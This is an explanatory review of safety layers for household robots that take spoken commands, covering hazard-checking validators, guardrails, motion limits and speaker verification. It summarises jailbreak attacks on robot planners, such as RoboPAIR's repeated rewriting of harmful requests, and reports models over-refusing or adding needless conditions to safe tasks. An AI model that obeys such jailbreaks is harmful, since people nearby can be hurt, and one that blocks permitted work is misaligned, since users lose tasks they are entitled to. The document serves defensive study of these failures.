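This gives 12 combinations to examine. For each hazard, the model records its severity, whether the robot can prevent it, and a level of certainty for its assessment. It also lists missing facts and marks those critical to the decision. It is instructed to flag any missing information about the person instead of assuming that there is no danger.

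Obi and colleagues loosely adapted the four types from ISO 13482 and ISO 12100. They cite clauses 5.2 and 5.3 of ISO 13482 for physical hazards and clause 5.4 for psychological ones, but in the 2014 edition those clauses cover battery charging, energy storage and start-up. SafeGate's approval of a command is therefore not evidence that the robot complies with either standard.

The next step ties each hazard to a template from a library that people have written. A template for carrying sharp objects, for example, would contain the conditions that make carrying them safe, with blanks for the object and the person. Fixed rules then make the decision. SafeGate goes through them in this order and stops at the first that applies:

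1. Reject if a hazard with a template is severe (rated "high" or "critical") and the robot can't prevent it.
2. Defer if a hazard with a template is severe and the model doesn't know whether the robot can prevent it.
3. Defer if any hazard has no template.
4. Defer if a critical fact is missing.
5. Defer if a hazard with a template is critical but the model is unsure that it has identified it correctly.
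6. Otherwise, authorize.

When SafeGate defers a command, it usually asks a question and runs the analysis again with the answer. If a hazard has no template, SafeGate instead asks the user to add one. The person giving the command may therefore also write its safety conditions, so it is important to know who that person is.

If SafeGate authorizes the command, it combines the conditions from all the matching templates into a "task safety contract". Some conditions must hold throughout the task, some must hold before a particular action, and some describe dangers that must never occur. The planner receives the contract in plain language and writes a plan. Another program then simulates the plan, tracking where the robot and the objects are, what the robot is holding, which objects are hot or sharp, and how close people are, and checks the conditions at each step. The planner can repair a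 plan that fails, but if the repairs keep failing, SafeGate rejects the command. The same contract applies once the robot is moving, and any violation halts the robot.

### One command through the rules

Suppose someone says, "Take the kitchen knife to the person at the table," and the robot's profile of that person doesn't include their age. At the task level, the model lists the blade as a severe physical hazard that the robot can prevent. At the environment level, it adds that the path to the table passes someone at the sink. At the user level, it marks the recipient's unknown age as critical.

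If the library has templates for both hazards and the robot can prevent both, the first three rules don't apply. The missing age triggers the fourth, so the robot asks, "Is the person at the table an adult?" If the answer is yes, the model repeats its analysis with this new fact. No rule then applies, so SafeGate authorizes the command. The contract might require the blade to stay covered while the robot is near anyone, and the handle to face the recipient before the robot lets go. A plan that goes to the counter, grasps the knife, goes to the table and releases it would violate both conditions. The planner would have to add steps to cover the blade and turn the handle.

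If the answer is that the recipient is six, the model should list a young child holding a sharp knife as a new hazard. If it rates this hazard as severe and impossible for the robot to prevent, the first rule rejects the command. But the model could also label the hazard as one the robot can prevent by checking that an adult is present, and the command would then pass on that condition. The outcome depends heavily on the labels the model assigns, even though the rules are fixed.

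The profile in this example describes the person at the table, not the person who gave the order. Obi and colleagues define the "user" as the person being served, who in their example, "bring the hot coffee to my daughter," is the daughter. When a child says, "Bring me the knife," the speaker is also the user, so SafeGate could catch that case if it knew the child's age. If a visitor says, "Take Grandma her pills," the analysis covers the grandmother's age, mobility and state of mind, but not whether the visitor is allowed to give her medicine. SafeGate therefore "authorizes" a task if it looks safe, without checking whether the speaker has permission to order it.

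### A hazard that the model never lists

Obi and colleagues define safety formally. Let H be the set of foreseeable hazardous situations for a command, and let s₀, s₁, …, sₙ be the states that the robot and its surroundings pass through as it carries out the plan. The command is safe if

for every state sᵢ and every situation h in H, h does not occur in sᵢ.

In practice, the robot has the model's list of hazards instead of H, and that list may be incomplete. If the list is empty, any plan satisfies the condition.

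A user might say "Put the knife in the bottom drawer" in a home with a toddler who opens drawers. The robot can do this without touching or approaching anyone, but the toddler could find the knife an hour later. If the model doesn't list this danger, none of the first five rules applies and the sixth authorizes the command. The contract then contains no condition about children and drawers, so the plan passes its check and the monitor isn't set to detect the danger during the movement. The rule about hazards without templates doesn't help, because it applies only when the model has identified a danger that the library doesn't cover.

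A mislabeled hazard can let a dangerous command through, just as a missed hazard can. Obi and colleagues write that all identified hazards in an authorized command are preventable, but their rules don't ensure this. If the model rates an unpreventable hazard as moderate and the library has a template for it, the command passes. The rules also ignore probability, which is one of the two parts of ISO's definition of risk. They treat an unlikely serious injury the same as a likely one, unless the model leaves unlikely hazards off its list.

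Fixed rules still have advantages over letting the model decide. The same hazard report always leads to the same decision, and SafeGate logs the rule and the hazard that triggered it. If the robot refuses to carry the knife, an engineer can find out whether the model overrated the danger or the library lacked a template, then fix the cause.

### How SafeGate performed

Obi and colleagues tested the first three stages, up to the decision, on 230 household and assistance commands they had written and labeled as safe, unsafe or ambiguous. They compared SafeGate with two language models that judged each command from a single prompt, and with two earlier systems, SELP and RoboGuard. SELP takes constraints from the instruction and keeps a language model's plans within them. SafeGate, SELP and RoboGuard ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The table's counts for ambiguous commands are calculated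 from the published percentages.

| System | Safe commands accepted (of 83) | Unsafe commands accepted (of 100) | Ambiguous commands deferred (of 46) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 77 (92.8%) | 0 | 13 (28.3%) |
| GPT-4o alone | 43 (51.8%) | 0 | 42 (91.3%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 10 (12.0%) | 0 | 33 (71.7%) |
| SELP | 71 (85.5%) | 26 | cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 62 (74.7%) | 39 | cannot defer |

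GPT-4o alone also accepted none of the unsafe commands, so SafeGate's extra structure did not catch more unsafe commands in this test, but it did let the same model accept 34 more of the safe ones. GPT-4o alone deferred on ordinary requests such as "bring the towel from the shelf", while SafeGate could accept more of them because it names specific hazards and looks up how to prevent them. A perfect score on 100 commands still leaves some room for error, since a system that wrongly accepts 3% of unsafe commands would get all 100 right about 5% of the time.

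SafeGate did worst on ambiguous commands. The correct response to all 46, according to the test's labels, was to ask for more information, but SafeGate asked about only 13 and accepted or rejected the other 33. Obi and colleagues suggest that it could resolve many of them through its structured reasoning, but they don't report how many it accepted. The 0% figure covers only commands labeled unsafe, so it would not include any dangerous command that was labeled ambiguous and accepted. One likely reason SafeGate asked so rarely is that the fourth rule applies only if the model marks the missing fact as critical.

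In a second test, the three robot systems were tested on 30 hazardous scenarios in a simulated home. Ten combined harmless elements into something dangerous, ten lacked important information, and ten involved an action that would leave a danger behind. SafeGate authorized none of the 30, while RoboGuard authorized 28. SELP authorized all ten with missing information because it checks only the text of the command. Nothing in the text "bring the bottle to the person" violates a constraint, even if the bottle holds bleach.

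SafeGate handled missing information perfectly here but scored 28.3% on the ambiguous commands. These results are hard to reconcile, though the missing information may have been more obvious in these scenarios. All 30 scenarios were hazardous, so a robot that refused every command would have scored just as well. The trials on a physical robot produced only qualitative results.

### RoboGuard: rules written in advance

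RoboGuard accepted 39% of the unsafe commands in SafeGate's test, but in its creators' tests it stopped nearly every unsafe plan. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, who describe it in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), designed it mainly to counter jailbreaking, in which someone words a request so that a language model ignores its safety training.

The designer gives RoboGuard a few general rules and a description of the robot's possible actions. In the tests, the rules were "respect privacy", "do not physically harm anyone" and "stay away from hazardous areas". While the robot is running, RoboGuard also receives a map that lists the objects and regions around it and how they connect. A separate language model applies each rule to this map and writes the result in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually be true. In one example,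 the map contains a person, a drill and a doorway, and the model produces three constraints:

- G(!goto(person_1)): never go to the person.
- G(!inspect(drill_1)): never inspect the drill.
- G(goto(doorway_1) → F(!goto(doorway_1))): after going to the doorway, eventually leave it, so as not to block it.

Here G means "always", F means "eventually" and the exclamation mark means "not". RoboGuard joins the constraints into one formula and turns it into an automaton, a diagram of states with permitted transitions. It then translates the robot's proposed plan into the same vocabulary and runs it through the automaton one action at a time. The robot may carry out the plan if it ends in an acceptable state; otherwise, RoboGuard discards it and falls back on the safety constraints. The published algorithm keeps or discards the plan as a whole, although Ravichandran and colleagues describe this as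 following the user's preferences as far as safety allows.

The model that applies the safety rules to the current room and writes the constraints never receives the user's request. A clever argument for ramming someone can therefore mislead the planner, but not the model that writes the constraints. SafeGate lacks this protection because its hazard-listing model receives the command.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard against seven harmful behaviors, such as blocking an emergency exit, finding a weapon, and colliding with a person. They wrote ten versions of each and tried them in three simulated environments. One attack, RoboPAIR, uses a language model to rewrite a request repeatedly until the robot's planner complies. It produced unsafe plans in 92.3% of attempts without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. When the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal state, the rate rose only to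 5.2%. RoboGuard allowed all ten safe tasks, and on a physical robot it stopped every attack.

The constraint-writing model's reasoning contributed a lot to these results. In a test on maps of an office building, the attack succeeded 4.3% of the time when the model reasoned through each rule before writing its constraint, and 12.8% when it wrote the constraints directly. The automaton enforces the formula exactly but doesn't check whether a constraint is missing from it. RoboGuard thus has the same basic weakness as SafeGate, except that the omission is a constraint rather than a hazard.

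### Why RoboGuard's two results differ

The difference is probably due mainly to the kind of danger in each test. RoboGuard's seven behaviors were openly harmful, and its three rules covered them well. Many of the commands in SafeGate's test were dangerous because of a missing fact or a later consequence. A constraint such as "never go to the person" can prevent a collision, but constraints written only in terms of going and inspecting can't express that the robot doesn't know what is in a bottle.

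The same constraint may help explain why RoboGuard rejected a quarter of the safe commands in SafeGate's test. In the original RoboGuard tests, the safe tasks were finding objects and inspecting harmless places, so the robot could stay away from people. An assistive robot has to approach people to hand them things, so a rule against going near anyone would block "Bring me my glasses".

RoboGuard's performance also depends on the rules it is given, and Obi and colleagues don't list the ones they used. They tested commands before the robot had made a plan, while RoboGuard normally checks a plan and repeats the check as the map changes. In an example from Ravichandran and colleagues, someone orders the robot to find a person and run into them. The map contains no person at first, so RoboGuard allows the robot to explore. Once a person appears on the map, RoboGuard writes a new constraint and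 blocks the collision, which a single check at the start would have had to predict.

Each system did best on a test that its own creators designed, so neither set of figures is a good estimate of performance in a home. RoboGuard's results show that a few general rules can stop blatant abuse, even when someone tries hard to get around them, but SafeGate's test shows that such rules are a poor defense against ordinary requests with a hidden danger.

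### A larger rule book

An obvious remedy is to write more rules. In *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this for a tabletop robot arm, with 93 safety rules in plain language. Only a few rules apply to any one task, so a small trained model uses the task and a scene description to select the relevant ones for the planner.

That selection was difficult. On 150 combinations of task and scene that the model had not seen in training, it found only 37.5% of the rules that applied, and 40.2% of the rules it picked were relevant. It chose exactly the right set in 2.7% of cases. Picking the rules whose wording was closest to the task and scene did worse, finding 24.3% of those that applied. A larger rule book therefore doesn't necessarily protect people better, because the robot may fail to apply a rule about knives and children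 when a child asks for a knife.

Wu and colleagues therefore added a second check, in which a vision-language model inspects the finished plan together with the camera image. The model either passes the plan or supplies a corrected set of rules for another attempt. After three failures, the robot calls for human help. On 390 plans from unfamiliar scenes, three versions of the check made the right pass-or-fail decision in 90% to 97.7% of cases. They were less reliable at writing full corrections. Among the bad plans they correctly failed, their output matched the expected correction in only 35.3% to 67.1% of cases.

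The inspector can catch a hazard that the first model missed, which SafeGate's fixed rules can't do. In one demonstration, the robot had to put a roll of tape on a shelf, and the safer plan began by moving a pair of scissors out of the way. However, the complete system was unreliable. Wu and colleagues ran it on 50 scenes in five groups of ten, letting it learn from its corrections after each group. A plan succeeded if it passed inspection and a human reviewer found it safe and complete. The success rates for the five groups were, in order, 30%, 40%, 20%, 20% and 50%. Some of the failed plans may have been incomplete rather than dangerous. With only ten scenes in each group, the final rise is weak evidence of learning.

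### Current models are often too cautious

The agents in the SafeAgentBench experiments rarely rejected openly hazardous tasks, but the strongest models of late 2026 have nearly the opposite problem. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,632 robot tasks, 1,092 with a single image and 540 with a sequence of images showing a task in progress. For each task, the model had to choose whether to proceed, refuse, ask for clarification, or proceed under stated safety constraints. In the sequences, it could also choose to recover from a failure by itself or hand over to a human.

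A decision counted as fully correct only if the model chose the right response, identified the danger where there was one, and proposed a suitable next step. Cui and colleagues also measured three kinds of error:

- Harmful acceptance is the share of tasks calling for refusal on which the model proceeded.
- Under-conservatism is the share of tasks calling for refusal, clarification, constraints or human help on which the model simply proceeded.
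- Over-conservatism is the share of tasks that were safe to carry out directly on which the model chose any other response.

The table gives some of the results in percent, with single images before the slash and sequences after it.

| Model | Fully correct | Harmful acceptance | Under-conservatism | Over-conservatism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1 / 61.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 4.6 / 3.4 | 49.2 / 42.1 |
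| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8 / 57.2 | 0.4 / 1.3 | 6.5 / 7.0 | 41.7 / 26.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.5 / 52.8 | 0.0 / 2.5 | 5.2 / 10.2 | 47.0 / 31.6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 20.8 / 7.6 | 16.9 / 78.5 | 46.0 / 75.0 | 22.3 / 10.5 |

Claude Opus 5.5 never went ahead with a harmful task, but it held back on nearly half of the single-image tasks it could have carried out directly, such as slicing a cucumber already on a cutting board. Unclear labels don't explain this, because when three other experts relabeled a sample without seeing the original answers, their majority agreed with 96% of the single-image tasks marked as safe to carry out directly. The small Qwen model, which is closer in size to what a robot could run on board, mostly made the opposite error, going ahead with 78.5% of the sequence tasks it should have refused.

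Over-conservatism covers more than refusals. For example, a model that would slice the cucumber but adds an unnecessary condition about keeping people away counts as over-conservative. Claude Opus 5.5's 49.2% over-conservatism rate therefore overstates how often a robot using it would fail to do a safe task. A model can also easily achieve a low harmful-acceptance rate by being less useful, since one that always refuses scores 0% on harmful acceptance and 100% on over-conservatism.

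Safety training can make a model too cautious. Cui and colleagues trained a slightly larger Qwen model on 40,000 examples of safe and unsafe situations. On the sequences, harmful acceptance fell from 13.9% to zero, but over-conservatism rose from 47.4% to 71.9%. The trained model also handed over to a human in 55.6% of the cases where it could have recovered alone, up from 7.1% before training.

Overcaution is a bigger problem in a home than in a balanced test because few household commands are dangerous. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 commands are dangerous. At the rates in its own test, SafeGate would stop all 10 and about 72 of the 990 safe ones, so about one stop in eight would be justified. GPT-4o alone would stop about 477 safe commands, and only one stop in 49 would be justified. People who get that many needless refusals will probably look for ways around the check or switch it off.

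EmbodiSafety also shows that safety checks are less accurate when they use only the words of a command. Without the image, GPT-5.6 Sol's share of fully correct decisions on single-image tasks fell from 50.3% to 32.3%. On image sequences, removing all but the current image lowered its score from 57.4% to 43.1%. A validation layer that receives only a structured request is at a similar disadvantage unless another component supplies a good description of the scene. The tests used images from a video generator, and no robot moved, so the results measure judgment under fairly clean conditions.

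Many household requests call for precautions rather than refusal, and strong models are worse at choosing the precautions than at recognizing the danger. GPT-6 Astra chose the right response and identified the risk correctly in 107 of the sequences that called for constraints. In 29 of those 107, it still proposed an unsuitable next step or covered fewer than half of the necessary constraints. Even when a model correctly concludes that the robot should carry a knife with care, the planner and the controller need specific instructions for the grip, the route and the distance from people.

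## What limits are enforced on the movement itself?

A validation layer approves a command before the robot moves, based on the information available at that moment. Suppose the owner asks for the kitchen knife, and the layer approves provided the robot keeps the blade away from everyone. If a child then runs into the kitchen and the knife slips in the gripper so that the blade points outward, the movement becomes dangerous even though the approval was correct when it was given.

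Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* that a passed check shows only that an action satisfied a particular version of a safety requirement, using particular evidence, at a particular time. The version checked may be incomplete. In their main example, a robot has to move a desk lamp whose cord has looped around the handle of a glass pitcher. A check for collisions between the arm and the pitcher would pass, but the cord would still drag the pitcher off the table. The evidence may also be out of date. A robot that stopped halfway through rinsing a paint-covered cloth may still have the cloth recorded as clean and use it to wipe a light-colored chair.

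A robot may notice a danger too late to respond safely. Tsai and colleagues report no experiments of their own, but they cite one in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds and spilled it, because the water tilted by 22.3 degrees. When the controller accounted for the liquid, the tilt fell to 5.3 degrees, but the stop took 0.87 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers another 22 cm in that extra time, so a robot carrying a full cup has to start braking earlier than one carrying an empty cup.

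### Reach, speed, force and separation

Designers set limits that the robot's controller checks many times a second while the robot moves. The robot can check part of each limit before it plans anything, but the rest depends on what happens during the movement.

| Limit | Before planning | Only during motion |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Is the target within the arm's range and outside forbidden areas? | Is the arm where the controller expects it to be? |
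| Speed | Does the request call for more than the maximum speed? | How fast are the arm and the object moving? |
| Force | Is the object light enough to lift? | How hard is the arm pressing on something? |
| Separation | Is someone already standing at the target? | How far away are people who may be moving? |

None of VoiceGuard's five checks measures the distance to a person or the force of a contact.

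A robot can't measure the force of a collision before it happens, so designers turn force limits into speed limits. To find such speed limits, Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, had a robot arm hit a measuring device ten times at each of five speeds. They then calculated the highest speed at which a collision would stay within the force and pressure limits for each part of the body. Those limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. It covers 29 regions of the body and distinguishes between a blow the person can recoil from and contact that traps a hand or an arm.

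Safe limits on movement depend on the object in the gripper as well as the arm. The industrial robot standard ISO 10218-2, published as *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because designers can only verify the safety of a whole application, including the tool and the task. A speed that is safe when the arm carries a towel may be unsafe when it carries a knife, because a blade concentrates force on a small area.

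### How far to stay from people

ISO/TS 15066 also gives a formula for the protective separation distance, which is the distance the robot needs in order to stop before it reaches a person. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, write it as

Sₚ = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z_d + Z_r.

In the table's example, an arm moves toward a person at 0.5 m/s. The arm takes 0.15 seconds to react and then brakes at 2.5 m/s². *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) used the same two settings for an industrial arm. Braking from 0.5 m/s takes 0.2 seconds. The person walks toward the arm at 1.6 m/s, the speed designers assume when the robot can't measure a person's speed. Within half a meter they assume 2.0 m/s, but the example uses 1.6 m/s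 throughout. The measurement errors are close to those Bricher and Müller found for a depth camera and their arm.

| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sₕ | How far the person moves while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.15 + 0.2) | 0.560 m |
| Sᵣ | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 0.5 × 0.15 | 0.075 m |
| Sₛ | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.5² / (2 × 2.5) | 0.050 m |
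| C | How far a body part can enter the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | included in Z_d for this camera | 0 |
| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | measured | 0.150 m |
| Z_r | Error in the robot's own position | measured | 0.010 m |
| Sₚ | Protective separation distance | sum | 0.845 m |

Two thirds of the distance comes from the person's movement. Halving the arm's speed reduces the total to 0.61 m, but slow perception can add much more distance than the lower speed saves. At the original speed, the distance would rise to 2.21 m if the system took 0.8 seconds to detect the person and react. Such delays are realistic for image recognition, since Bricher and Müller found that latency alone could add nearly 1.4 m.

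Many installations use two fixed zones instead of continuously recalculating the distance. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a typical arrangement with a laser scanner. The robot runs at full speed when nobody is in the outer zone, slows proportionally as a person approaches, and stops when the person enters the inner zone.

Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 with the previous one. They found that the separation formulas, in Annex L of Part 2, are now binding on anyone who claims to comply with the standard. The force and pressure limits are in Annex M, which is only informative, although the main text refers to it and requires designers to measure contact forces. The new edition also defines "reduced speed" as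 at most 250 mm/s.

None of this is binding on a household robot. ISO excludes consumer products, aids for people with physical impairments, and places open to the public or to adults who don't work there. The kitchen robot and VoiceGuard's wheelchair arm are therefore outside its scope, though their designers can still use the formula.

A strict separation distance would also make many household tasks impossible, because a robot can't hand someone a cup from 0.85 m away. Bricher and Müller let the robot continue inside that distance, but only at speeds that would keep a collision within the force and pressure limits. In a screw-tightening task with one worker, their best version took over 15% less time than the same robot with a laser scanner. There may be no safe contact speed for a robot holding a knife, so it would do better to put the knife on the table for the person to pick up.

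### How a safety filter corrects a movement

The separation formula gives a distance at which to brake. A control barrier function is a more flexible way to keep a robot within a limit, because it tells the controller how quickly the robot may approach that limit. The designer chooses a quantity h that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The robot starts with h at or above zero, and every movement must then satisfy

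dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and γ is a positive rate constant. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all.

Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a person who is standing still, and γ is 1 per second. If d is the distance between them, then h = d − 0.5. When the robot approaches at speed v, h falls at the same speed, so the condition becomes

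v ≤ d − 0.5.

The robot may approach the person at up to 0.5 m/s when it is 1.0 m away and 0.2 m/s when it is 0.7 m away, and it must stop approaching at 0.5 m. If it starts at 1.0 m and always moves as fast as the rule allows, it will be 0.68 m away after one second and 0.52 m away after three, but it will never get closer than 0.5 m.

The safety filter applies this condition to each movement that the planner proposes. If the movement satisfies the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, it solves a small optimization problem to find the permitted movement closest to the proposed one:

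minimize ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where u is the movement that the robot will carry out. For example, at 0.7 m the planner might propose moving at 0.4 m/s toward the person and 0.3 m/s sideways. The filter would cut the first part to 0.2 m/s and leave the second alone, so the robot would start to steer around the person.

A higher γ lets the robot work faster near people but requires harder braking. With γ at 10 per second, the rule would allow the robot to approach at 5 m/s from 1.0 m away, but it would then have to brake at 50 m/s². The arm in the earlier example brakes at 2.5 m/s². Parma and colleagues address this by basing h on how close the robot and person would get if the robot started an emergency stop now, minus a margin of 0.25 m. Their prediction includes the person's current speed and acceleration, as well as the robot's reaction time and braking.

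In a 15,000-second simulation, a conventional controller that limits speed according to the separation rule ran at 15% of the planned speed on average and completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place task. A simple version of the new filter completed 994 laps but strayed far from the planned path, which could make the arm hit furniture or surprise people. A second version, which could slow down along the path and had a limit on how far it could stray, had 63% less average path error than the simple one. All the controllers were tested against the same recording of human movement, so the results don't show how people would react to the robot.

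### From a spoken restriction to a limit

In these examples, an engineer chose the limit in advance. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) describes a filter for wheeled robots that lets people add restrictions in ordinary language, such as "move slowly near the crib". The filter takes text, so a spoken restriction would first need speech recognition.

The language model GPT-4o turns the restriction into a template with five fields: the type of restriction, the object, the distance to keep, the maximum speed and the maximum turning speed. "Keep 0.25 m away from cars" fills the first three directly. "Be quiet around the bed" is vaguer, so the model must translate it into a distance or a speed. If the restriction is ambiguous or conflicts with another, the model is instructed to ask for clarification.

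The robot then has to find the object. One vision model roughly outlines the region of the camera image that matches the word "crib". Another accurately outlines everything in the image but doesn't match the outlines to the word. The system keeps the accurate outlines that overlap enough with the rough region. It then uses depth measurements to place the crib in three dimensions, combines views from different positions, and projects the result onto a floor map. The map stores the crib's location for when the camera no longer sees it.

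To enforce the restriction, the filter simulates many short sequences of movements from the robot's current position and finds the smallest safety margin along each one. The simpler form of the filter allows the proposed movement if the predicted path keeps a large enough margin, and otherwise switches to the safest sequence it found. A smoother form looks for the acceptable movement closest to the proposed one, using a rule modeled on control barrier functions. The simpler form takes about 2 milliseconds and the smoother form about 10.

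Feng and colleagues tested each of 22 restrictions or combinations of restrictions five times in simulated homes, gardens and other places. They compared their filter with one that only avoided collisions. The counts in the table are calculated from their percentages and, for the exclusion zones, from the reported timeouts.

| Type of restriction | Trials | Obeyed, collision filter only | Obeyed, language filter | Obeyed and reached the goal, language filter |
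|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep out of an area | 20 | 5 | 20 | 18 |
| Don't go underneath something | 25 | 20 | 25 | 23 |
| Keep a distance | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Slow down near something | 30 | 5 | 28 | 27 |
| Combination | 15 | 5 | 14 | 11 |
| Vague warning | 10 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| All | 110 | 35 | 107 | 93 |

The language filter rarely broke a restriction. It more often failed by not reaching the goal in time, usually because it marked too large an area as forbidden or kept overriding the planner. In a separate test, the language model produced a correct template in 52 of 60 attempts, and the other eight led to a request for clarification.

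These results are good, but the test conditions were easy. The simulated sensors were perfect, the surroundings didn't move, and the robot received every restriction before it set off. In a test in a real, cluttered office, a small robot obeyed "Don't go under the standing desk". With only the collision filter, it tried the shortcut underneath. The system doesn't yet cover robot arms, so it couldn't enforce a restriction on how to hold a knife.

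### What the guarantee depends on

The proof that a control barrier function keeps h at or above zero assumes that the robot measures h correctly. In the 0.5 m example, suppose the camera overestimates every distance by 0.15 m. When the person is 0.85 m away, the filter receives a distance of 1.0 m and allows an approach at 0.5 m/s instead of 0.35 m/s. The robot can then come as close as 0.35 m to the person without the filter detecting a violation. An old measurement can cause a larger error. If a person walks toward the robot at 1.6 m/s and the reading is 0.3 seconds old, the measured distance is 0.48 m too long.

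The proof also assumes that a permitted movement always exists. If the person in the example walks toward the robot at 1.6 m/s from 1.0 m away, the condition requires the robot to retreat at 1.1 m/s. An arm bolted to a counter may be unable to do that. When Parma and colleagues' controller finds no permitted movement, it brakes as hard as it can. This is sensible for an empty gripper but could throw hot coffee at the person. Feng and colleagues' filter has no formal guarantee of lasting safety, because it looks only a short way ahead and tests a random sample of movements.

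Finally, the model of the robot must be accurate, including its stopping time. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balancing software and on where it is in its stride. Designers can therefore only base the separation distance on the longest stopping time they have measured.

Perception is probably the most serious of these weaknesses in a home. Tsai and colleagues describe 30 trials of another system, CORE, in which a four-legged robot worked out its own safety rules from camera images. Its remaining failures came from misunderstanding the situation or putting a boundary in the wrong place, and none came from failing to enforce a correct boundary.

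### The same limits for every speaker

Neither the separation formula nor the control barrier function contains a term for the person who gave the command. A designer might want the robot to move more slowly near a child, but that limit would depend on who is close to the robot, regardless of who gave the command.

The movement limits still help when the check on the speaker fails. If a stranger uses a recording of the owner's voice to order the robot to swing its arm at someone, the filter slows or stops the arm just as it would for the owner. The limits reduce the harm an unauthorized command can do, although they can't detect that it is unauthorized.

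Many harmful commands, like the order to bring a six-year-old a knife, break no motion limit. If a stranger calls "Open the front door" through the window, the robot could obey within its limits as long as the handle is within reach, the door needs only a gentle pull, and nobody is standing within 0.85 m of the arm. It could also stay within its limits while taking someone's medicine out of a locked cabinet or moving a wheelchair user's phone to a high shelf.

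Stricter limits wouldn't solve this. A restriction like "stay away from the front door" would block the stranger's command, but it would also stop the robot from opening the door for the owner. Feng and colleagues' template has no field for the speaker either, so their filter cannot distinguish a restriction set by the owner from one set by a visitor. The robot needs evidence of who is speaking to open the door for one person and refuse another.

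## How does a robot recognize a voice, and how often is it wrong?

A spoken command gives a robot some evidence of who is speaking. Speaker verification software compares the voice with one the robot stored earlier. The software makes mistakes even when nobody is trying to fool it with a recording or a synthetic voice, and it makes far more of them in a busy kitchen than on the recordings researchers usually use for tests.

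### Turning a voice into a score

Before a robot can recognize its owner's voice, the owner has to enrol by supplying samples of speech. A neural network turns each sample into a voice embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes how the person sounds. The assistant described in *EgoMem* (2025), which recognizes users by face and voice, uses lists of 256 numbers. In training, the network learns to produce similar lists for the same person and different lists for different people. The owner's voice doesn't have to be in the training data.

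Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CBW*, describe the usual procedure. If the owner supplies n samples, x₁ to xₙ, and f is the network, the system stores the average embedding

v = (f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)) / n.

When a new command x arrives, the system measures how similar its embedding is to v. A common measure is cosine similarity,

s = f(x) · v / (‖f(x)‖ ‖v‖),

which compares the directions of the two lists and has a maximum of 1. The system accepts the speaker if s is above a threshold T.

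This example uses embeddings of only two numbers to show the arithmetic. If the owner's two samples give (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), the stored average is (0.7, 0.7). A new command with the embedding (0.9, 0.4) scores 0.93 against that average, and one with (0.9, −0.4) scores 0.36. With a threshold of 0.5, the system accepts the first speaker and rejects the second.

A designer who replaces the network has to set the threshold again, because networks scale their scores differently and a score of 0.5 doesn't mean a 50% chance that the speaker is the owner. *Benchmarking Speaker Embedders in the Sub-Second Regime for Real-Time Voice AI Agents* (Gautam, 2026) compared several networks on phone calls. The threshold that balanced the two kinds of error was about 0.33 for one network and 0.80 for another.

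Enrolling more people also raises the chance of accepting a stranger if the robot checks a voice against everyone enrolled and accepts any match. Li and colleagues distinguish this from checking a voice against one person. If a stranger has a 1% chance of matching each of four family members, and the four comparisons are independent, the stranger has a 3.9% chance of matching at least one of them.

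### Moving the threshold

A higher threshold lowers the false acceptance rate but raises the false rejection rate. The equal error rate is their value at the threshold where the two rates are equal. Researchers use it to compare systems because it reduces the trade-off to one number, but a robot doesn't have to operate at that threshold.

Suppose the owner's scores average 0.70 and other people's average 0.30, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. The owner gives the robot 90 commands a day and other people give it 10.

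| Threshold | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Owner's commands refused | Others' commands accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 15.9% | 0.1% | 0.1 a day | 48 a month |
| 0.50 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2 a day | 7 a month |
| 0.60 | 0.1% | 15.9% | 14 a day | 0.4 a month |

The equal error rate is 2.3%. A threshold of about 0.53 would give a false acceptance rate of roughly 1% and a false rejection rate of roughly 5%. At exactly those rates, the robot would wrongly refuse 4.5 of the owner's 90 commands a day (90 × 0.05). It would accept 0.1 of the 10 commands a day from other people (10 × 0.01), or about three a month.

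Gautam recommends a threshold at or above the balance point for voice assistants, because refusing the user only leads to a quick clarifying question, while accepting a bystander's remark corrupts the conversation. But 14 refusals a day would annoy most owners, so a robot should use a threshold as high as 0.60 only for dangerous requests.

The monthly total can also obscure how repeated attempts raise one person's chance of being accepted. If an unauthorized person tries 20 times, and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one acceptance is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

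Real attempts by the same person are not independent, because the voice is the same each time. An average false acceptance rate of 1% could mean that everyone gets through on one attempt in a hundred, or that one person in a hundred gets through every time and nobody else does. In the second case, 20 attempts are no better than one for a randomly chosen person, but the owner's sister may be the one who always succeeds. False rejections also cluster, since an owner with a cold may be rejected repeatedly all day.

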